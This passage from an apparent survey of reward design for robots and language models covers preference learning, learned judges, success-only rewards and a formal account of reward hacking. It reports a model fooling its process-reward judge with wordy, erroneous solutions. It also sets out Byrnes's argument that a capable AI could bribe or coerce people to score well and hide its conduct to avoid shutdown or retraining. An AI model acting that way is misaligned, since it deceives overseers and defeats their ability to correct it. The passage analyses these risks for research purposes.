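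Labelling every demonstration of every new task would be a lot of work, so people label demonstrations only for a first set of tasks. The model learns from these to carry out a named preference and to recognise which preference a demonstration shows. It then labels the demonstrations of a new task, and the robot trains on those.

In simulation, the recogniser was right 96.4% of the time. Hong and colleagues compared the full method with a robot that trained on the new task without labels. The two had similar success rates, at 89.2% and 88.0%, but the robot with labels followed the requested preference about 84% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the other.

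The tests on a real robot changed the task more. After learning to carry objects past an obstacle on a near or a far path, the robot had to push a bowl past one. After learning direct and bank shots in air hockey, it had to play billiards. With the new labels, it followed the command in 37 of 40 trials. Without them, it did so in 21 of 40, about as often as it would have by ignoring the command.

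Training on the new task without labels made the robot worse at obeying commands. In simulated tests of where to place an object and how high to grasp it, the robot obeyed the command 80% and 88% of the time before this training, and 52% and 50% afterward. Shuffling the labels had a similar effect, so the robot needed the right label on each demonstration. The method can't teach a manner that none of the demonstrations contain, and users can choose only from a fixed list.

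A fixed list is awkward for a request like "press a bit harder than before". Robledo and colleagues address this by giving every demonstration a position z on a scale, with distances that match differences in the robot's movements:

|z_i − z_j| ≈ β · d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the average distance between the robot's states in demonstrations i and j at matching times, and β is a learned constant. People label only the two ends of the scale, such as the gentlest wipe and the firmest. A language model reads the user's request and picks a number between them, and the robot's policy takes that number as an input. Robledo and colleagues tested this method on 30 simulated demonstrations of wiping a table and 15 real ones of folding a T-shirt. They report that it matched people's wishes more precisely, and with fewer labels, than giving the robot the request directly.

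### A push, a written reward and a row of shoes

People reveal preferences in other ways too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of them as choices. To interpret one, a robot needs to know which options the person had and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. If option c leads to the trajectory ψ(c), the model says that

P(c) is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

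where r is the reward the person really has in mind and β measures how reliably they choose the best option. With two trajectories and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If β is 0, the choice is random and contains no information.

Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal and a person may want it to stay off a rug. The table shows how they describe different kinds of evidence.

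| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the path around the rug to the path across it | Chosen the other path | The rug matters; nothing about the goal, since both paths reach it |
| Demonstrates a path | Taken any other path | Both the rug and the goal matter |
| Pushes the robot off its path | Pushed it any other way | The rug matters; nothing about the goal, since every corrected path still reaches it |
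| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping was better than what the robot was about to do |
| Writes a reward | Written a different one | The behaviour it produces is better than what the others would produce |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Left it in a different state | The actions that led to this state were worthwhile |

A push on a robot arm is an example of turning an option into a trajectory. Suppose an arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and someone pushes it 10 cm aside halfway through. Jeon and colleagues take the path that passes through the new point, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old one. Their measure of distance ties neighbouring moments together, because the person doesn't want a sudden 10 cm kink in the path. One such measure spreads the push evenly, so the new path is 5 cm from the old one a quarter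 of the way along, 10 cm in the middle and 5 cm at three quarters. The robot can then treat the push as a choice of this path over the paths that other pushes would have produced, and learn to keep away from laptops in general.

The same reasoning changes what a success-or-failure reward means. If a designer writes "1 for reaching the goal", a robot that takes this literally will give no weight to anything else. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the written reward is only evidence that the behaviour it produces would satisfy the designer. If the designer was thinking of a room without a rug, adding a penalty for rugs would not have changed the behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that the designer doesn't mind about rugs.

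The last row of the table comes from Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody must have thought it worth the effort to line them up. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is similar evidence, because people must have been walking around it.

Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that the people in a house do or don't care about a vase. If they care, they never break it. If they don't, they have a 20% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, so it would survive 20 crossings only about 1% of the time. A robot that finds the vase intact after 20 crossings can therefore be about 99% sure that they care. If the vase had been there for only the last crossing, the robot could be only 56% sure.

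So the robot has to know roughly how long people have been using the room. The room also reflects only some of their preferences. The robot can infer from it that people protect the vase, but not whether they prefer a smooth drive, because gentle and jolting drives leave the floor looking the same. The designer would have to learn about smoothness from comparisons, corrections or demonstrations.

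### Judges that grade success more finely

Training can take thousands of attempts, too many for people to watch, so researchers train models to judge videos of the attempts. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built one that grades each attempt from 1 to 5. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the team made failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off early.

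They then used the grades to train a real robot arm, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The person in the last row gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. RoboReward comes close to this on one task, but it doesn't grade how the robot succeeds. Under its instructions, an attempt should get a 5 if the final state meets all the requirements, so a robot that flings the monkey onto the towel can score as high as one that sets it down.

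In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train their judge on comparisons drawn from a collection of more than a million trajectories. The pairs set a success against a failure, more progress against less, the right task against the wrong one, or a normal video against one that runs partly backwards. None of these pairs contains two full successes that differ only in manner, so the judge mostly learns what success looks like. The judge also sees only eight frames of each video in a comparison, to stop it from using the length of an attempt as a sign of quality, and eight frames are too few to show a jolt.

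Robometer worked well for judging success. It helped raise a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, while the robot reached 55% with RoboReward, which often gave top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object. With Robometer, the robot also learned to avoid collisions, presumably because they had been making it fail.

### Learning from the robot's own successes

Tsao and colleagues need no people or examples beyond the success signal. Their *success visitation matching* adds a reward at every step, based on the robot's past attempts:

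reward = success + λ · log(w₊/w₋)

Here w₊ is how often successful attempts took this action in this state at this point, and w₋ is the same frequency for failed attempts. A cap keeps the logarithm from growing too large. In practice, a discriminator estimates the ratio, as with motion priors, but it compares the robot's successes with its failures instead of human examples with the robot's behaviour.

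They prove that if actions have no random effects, any policy that is best under the new reward also has the highest possible chance of success. The proof works because an action that once led to success can do so again. On four tasks where π0, a large pretrained robot model, initially succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, training needed about half as many steps to reach 90%. On three real tasks, the robot reached over 80%, including two on which it learned nothing from the success reward alone.

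The extra reward can still favour one of several equally successful behaviours, but which one depends on past failures rather than on anybody's preference. In the earlier example, 75% of successful crossings are rough and 25% are smooth. If the failures are half rough and half smooth, the logarithm is about +0.41 for rough motion and −0.69 for smooth motion, so the robot gets more reward for driving roughly. If 90% of the failures are rough, the values are about −0.18 and +0.92, so it gets more for driving smoothly.

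### Can a robot or a language model fool its judge?

A learned judge could assess how a goal is reached if people trained it on the right comparisons, but it makes mistakes, and a model trained with it tends to exploit them. A sound verifier checks less but is much harder to fool. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested a way to combine the two for language models that solve mathematics problems.

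Their judge is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a written solution. In one version of their experiment, they multiplied the step scores and used the product as the only reward. The judge's scores rose quickly, while the share of correct answers on a set of hard problems hardly changed. The model had learned to write wordy, neatly numbered solutions that contained basic errors. The solutions' average score was 0.03 from a second judge, compared with 0.51 from the judge used in training.

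VeriGate uses the judge only when every answer in a group is wrong, because the verifier's rewards then provide no guidance. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. When the judge is used, each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 get credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate then subtracts the group's average credit from each step's credit and divides by the standard deviation.

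If the model learns a phrase that raises every credit in a group equally, the subtraction removes the gain. The model could still gain from padding, though, because an extra step with a score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the credit of every step before it.

The table shows accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one set of problems and averaged over six.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Six sets |
|---|---|---|
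| Verifier only (GRPO) | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Judge only, scores multiplied | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| The same, used only when every answer is wrong | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Judge only, credit for each step | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| The same, used only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Limiting the judge to hopeless groups prevented most of the damage, however it gave its scores. The gain over the verifier alone is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%, but this is the average of the relative gains on the six sets. The absolute gain is 3.0 percentage points, and about two thirds of it comes from a single set. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no judge, averaged 26.6% and did better than VeriGate on MATH-500. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate gained 1.6 points, and the judge alone lost only about 1 point.

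VeriGate doesn't use the judge when every answer is right, because Agrawal and colleagues regard those problems as solved. A sound proof therefore still gets the same reward as one that reaches 1/4 by crossing out the sixes in 16/64. VeriGate makes the reward less sparse but leaves it just as underspecified.

Learning about manner requires a judge that ranks successes too, as the quality score in Prism-GRPO does. Deng and colleagues detected unwanted contact with a vision-language model whose F1 score was about 0.77, where 1 would mean no missed contacts and no false alarms. But the model's score counted for at most 0.2, so a failure couldn't score as high as a success even if the robot completely fooled the model.

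They also found that the method worked best when the quality score applied to every group, including groups with both successes and failures. The judge therefore influences all the training, and the limit of 0.2 doesn't make it more accurate. A robot could still get the full 0.2 by bumping into things only outside the camera's view.

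## Is it better to leave the way to the goal open?

Adding the missing preference brings its own mistakes, such as badly chosen weights and judges that a robot can fool. A designer can also leave the preference out on purpose. As Vasan and colleagues paraphrase it, the classic advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) is that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it.

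The main argument for this rule is that designers often don't know the best method. If they reward the one they have in mind, the system has little incentive to find a better one. For instance, a reward for grasping would have discouraged the robot that learned to push a can into place, even if pushing was more reliable. Silver and Sutton (2025) similarly argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that if a human expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the system can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. As an example of what a system can discover without such judgments, they cite AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

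### Reaching a target with and without guidance

Vasan and colleagues put the advice to the test in 2024. In simulation, an arm with two joints had to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. They compared three rewards:

- The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target at each step, or +1 if the fingertip was inside the target. Every attempt lasted 1,000 steps.
- The contact reward was 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise, again for 1,000 steps.
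- The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped moving, which ended the attempt.

With the minimum-time reward, the arm couldn't gain by failing early, because when it ran out of time, the experimenters moved it to a new starting position, kept the same target and kept adding up the penalties. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 points per reset, an arm that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps scores −385.

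Thirty arms trained with each reward. Those with the guiding reward learned fastest, and those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and least steadily. But after training, the minimum-time arms were about three times as fast at reaching a large target and about twice as fast at reaching a small one. They also stayed on the target longer. With the small target, they even scored higher on the guiding reward than the arms that had trained on it.

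The rewards differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that the improvement came from removing guidance. Only the minimum-time version required the fingertip to slow down, and only that version ended on arrival. The contact reward gave no guidance either, yet the arms trained on it did worse than the minimum-time arms.

The designers also wanted speed, and the minimum-time reward includes that preference. Vasan and colleagues didn't compare how jerky the motions were or how much energy they used. Their results therefore support leaving out hints about how to find the target, but not leaving out a preference for a gentle ride. A penalty of −1 per step favours the roughest version of the 10 m drive.

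### Four robots that sometimes succeeded by chance

Vasan and colleagues then used the minimum-time reward to train four real robots from camera images, without demonstrations. Before training, they let each robot act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often it reached its goal.

| Robot | Task | Chance successes | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring a camera on its wrist close to a bean bag | 8 to 13, depending on the time limit | 60,000 |
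| UR5 arm | Bring its fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 14 | 100,000 |
| Create, a mobile robot | Drive up to a green sticky note | 19 | 100,000 |
| Vector, a small mobile robot | Drive up to its charger | 11 | 160,000 |

All four learned their tasks in about one to four and a half hours of movement, not counting resets and charging. Vasan and colleagues also trained the two arms with guiding rewards. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and again stayed on the target longer.

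The robots could learn this way because their initial random policies sometimes reached the goal. Vasan and colleagues considered ten chance successes in 20,000 steps enough. Their algorithm stored the last 100,000 steps and learned from random batches of 256, so at that rate about one batch in eight would contain a success.

A designer can sometimes get more chance successes by changing the time limit. The Franka arm reached its goal about 13 times with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds, but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. A long limit gives a robot more time to reach the goal, but a robot stuck in a useless position can also stay there longer.

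A robot can learn from success rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. Random movements will eventually bring a camera close to a bean bag, but they will almost never fold a shirt. Many researchers now start from a pretrained robot model that already succeeds some of the time. Success rewards can still be too sparse, as they were for two of the real tasks that Tsao and colleagues tested.

### Do people specify too little or too much?

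Sutton and Barto's advice is most useful if people tend to put too much into an objective. To see whether they do, Rani and colleagues recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Half of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. They then had to write objectives that would produce the same behaviour.

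Each person did this in two ways. To set a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To set a reward, they filled in a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. One entry might give the robot 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

In the main study, only 8 of 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of 45 rewards, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to get right. People were asked for an end state, but the most common mistake was to include part of the procedure, a fact that was true only partway through. A person might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as part of the goal, even though the robot puts it down at the end of the video.

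The gap disappeared in two follow-up studies. In the first, with five people, animations in the videos showed when a fact stopped being true, and 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. In the second, 15 people gave points only for facts, not for actions, and 67% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct.

The other half of the original group predicted behaviour from an objective by choosing one of three videos. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards. People preferred goals, even though they were no better at using them. Of the 15 who wrote objectives, 13 found goals easier to specify and 11 found them more intuitive. Writing a reward also took them about 80% longer than writing a goal and required more mental effort.

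Rani and colleagues had also expected people to underspecify more often than overspecify, but the opposite happened. Of the 21 correct rewards, 16 contained more entries than necessary and 4 allowed other behaviour as well. Six of the eight correct goals contained unnecessary facts. About three quarters of the incorrect goals included facts that didn't belong, and very few left any out.

This gives the advice some support, because people often added steps along the way when they could have stated only the result. But the screen listed every fact in these small worlds, and the video showed exactly what the robot should do, so nobody had to remember unprompted that the robot might be carrying soup. We therefore can't infer from the study how often people forget a preference in a real room. The study also didn't test whether the extra entries kept a robot from finding a better solution, which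 is the main harm the advice is meant to prevent.

### How a success reward can select the worse policy

Leaving the manner open can create ties, and it can also favor a robot that is worth less to the designer. Suppose a smooth success is worth 1 to the designer, a rough success 0.4 and a failure 0. One robot always arrives but drives roughly. Another drives smoothly but fails on one trip in ten. A success-or-failure reward favors the first robot because it always arrives, although its trips are worth 0.4 on average to the designer and the second robot's are worth 0.9.

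| Policy | Smooth | Rough | Failed | Success reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rough | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Smooth but less reliable | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on the success reward would favour the first policy, although it is worth less than half as much. Yet the reward never scores a trip above one the designer would prefer. It scores both kinds of success above a failure, as the designer would, but gives both successes the same score.

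The mistake appears only when the reward is averaged over many trips. Counting a rough success as 1 instead of 0.4 exaggerates how much the designer gains when a rough arrival replaces a failure. The designer prefers the smooth policy as long as it succeeds more than 40% of the time, but on the success reward it scores lower than the rough policy unless it succeeds every time.

A small bonus for quality doesn't fully correct this. If a smooth success earns 1.2 and a rough one 1, the smooth policy scores higher only if it succeeds more than 83% of the time. To match the designer's values, the bonus would have to be 1.5, so that a smooth success earns 2.5 times as much as a rough one.

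### When can a simpler reward never mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when such reversals are possible. They call the reward used in training a *proxy* for the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may ignore a difference as long as it never reverses a ranking. The two policies in the table show that the success reward is hackable.

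Their main theorem shows how hard this is to avoid. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of possible policies must also contain at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. Two rewards are then unhackable on this set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

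The reason is that a return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, and the policy can shift a little in every direction, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other.

If the robot's policy produces 60% smooth successes, 30% rough successes and 10% failures, it has an average success reward of 0.90 and a value of 0.72. If training changes the shares to 55%, 38% and 7%, the success reward rises to 0.93 but the value falls to about 0.70.

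The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that hardly ever act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that both sets have volume, as the theorem requires.

The result is different if there are only finitely many policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, for any true reward there is a different, possibly simpler, reward that never reverses its ranking of the policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards only the attic isn't, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

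Rounding can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the ranking can be reversed, because cleaning the other two rooms earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen gives a reward of 0.5 to a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, but no reward to a robot that always cleans the kitchen. Yet the first robot is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1.

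Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers can't be sure that maximizing a reward for a narrow task will never conflict with their broader values. But they call their own definition of hackability "arguably too strict". It counts two rewards as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. For example, a dishwashing robot could, in principle, solve climate change instead. That policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but designers don't need to worry that the robot will fail to find it. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

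*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this test, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and a result counts as hacking only if its true reward is lower than that base policy's. If a robot starts with 60% smooth successes and 40% failures, training it into the always-rough policy lowers its value from 0.6 to 0.4, which is hacking. If it starts with 30% smooth successes and 70% failures, the same training raises its value from 0.3 to 0.4, which isn't hacking under this definition, even though a smooth policy could have been worth 0.9.

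### How much can openness cost?

A designer may only need to know that the loss will be small, even if some rankings could be reversed. The loss is easy to work out for a success-or-failure reward without a discount.

Suppose every failure is worth 0 and every success is worth between 1 − ε and 1, where ε (epsilon) is the most that a bad manner can take away. If a policy succeeds at rate S, its value V satisfies

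(1 − ε)S ≤ V ≤ S

Let p be the highest success rate that any policy can reach. A policy that maximizes success reaches p, so it is worth at least (1 − ε)p. No policy is worth more than p, since none succeeds more often than that. Maximizing success therefore loses at most

p − (1 − ε)p = εp

If the roughest possible success is still worth 0.95 and p is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.045. In the two-robot example, ε is 0.6 and p is 1, so the limit is 0.6, and the actual loss is 0.5. If training ends with a success rate δ below the best, the limit rises to εp + (1 − ε)δ.

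Some failures may also be worse than others. If the worst failure is worth −κ instead of 0, the limit becomes εp + κ(1 − p). If the success rate is 99% and a crash is 50 times as bad as an arrival is good, the second term alone is 0.5. If rewards are discounted, training may favour a policy that doesn't have the highest success rate, so the limit no longer applies.

In formal mathematics, ε can be close to zero. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. It learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. This is harmless if the user only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because a strange proof that passes a sound checker is still a proof. ε is larger if the user wants to teach students with the proof, or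 if a verifier checks only the final answer but the user also wants to rely on the reasoning.

The guarantee stops being useful once a success can be worse than a failure. Suppose a robot always delivers the soup but scalds someone on one trip in ten, and the designer values a safe delivery at 1 and a trip with a scalding at −10. The policy has a perfect success rate but an average value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so a robot that never moved would have been better. The formula could still cover this case with an ε of 11, but that would only limit the loss to 11, while standing still would lose at most 1. More training can make things worse, because each additional success may reduce the total value.

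To judge the risk of leaving the way to the goal open, a designer has to consider the worst way the system could succeed, which may be much worse than the typical way. In a board game, the system can make only legal moves. A system that can spend money, write software and influence people has many more ways to reach a goal, including some the designer would never accept.

### Silver and Sutton against Byrnes

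Silver and Sutton want AI systems to act in that wider world and to learn mainly from the results. They would base rewards on measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Most of these signals are graded, but like a success reward, they measure results and leave the method open.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that a single reward signal wouldn't make a system do what its user wants. They propose that a neural network select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For somebody who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user can also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the reward while the system learns. Silver and Sutton argue that if a system told to make paperclips began to worry people, the reward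 could change before the system used up the Earth's resources.

Silver and Sutton describe this as a sketch and say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They acknowledge that systems that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that more safety research is needed. But they think feedback can often correct a bad reward step by step, much as people change the goals they set for each other when someone starts gaming those goals.

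Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably learn this way, but thinks the plan for its rewards would fail. He argues that a sufficiently capable system could score well on each proposed signal by terrible means. It could force the user to exercise, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. To get a good Spanish exam result, it could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, it could coerce the user into reporting it.

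In terms of the bound, the forced exercise counts as a success but is far worse than a failure. Byrnes also doubts that adjusting the mix of signals would help. He argues that if every available combination rewards something dangerous, even a clever way of choosing among them will pick a dangerous one. He admits that he had to guess some details of the proposal, because Silver and Sutton describe it only briefly.

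The two sides disagree most clearly about correction. Byrnes grants that developers can now train a system, see what goes wrong, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once a system can foresee that people might switch it off or retrain it. A system that plans well would treat correction as another obstacle to its goal, and could hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it.

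Byrnes says that rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Writing the reward more carefully is difficult because it has to be code, a point that also appears in the June 2025 follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*. He still thinks a safe reward probably exists, and he is working on the problem. He says his argument doesn't apply in the same way to today's language models, which get most of their behaviour from human text.

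Neither side offers an experiment. Silver and Sutton don't explain how feedback would catch a harmful success the user can't see, such as one obtained by bribing an examiner. Byrnes's examples show that such successes would earn a high reward, but not that training would find them, and his prediction that correction will fail depends on abilities he expects to emerge in the future. Trial and error has already had mixed results in simpler cases, such as the driving rewards Knox and colleagues examined.
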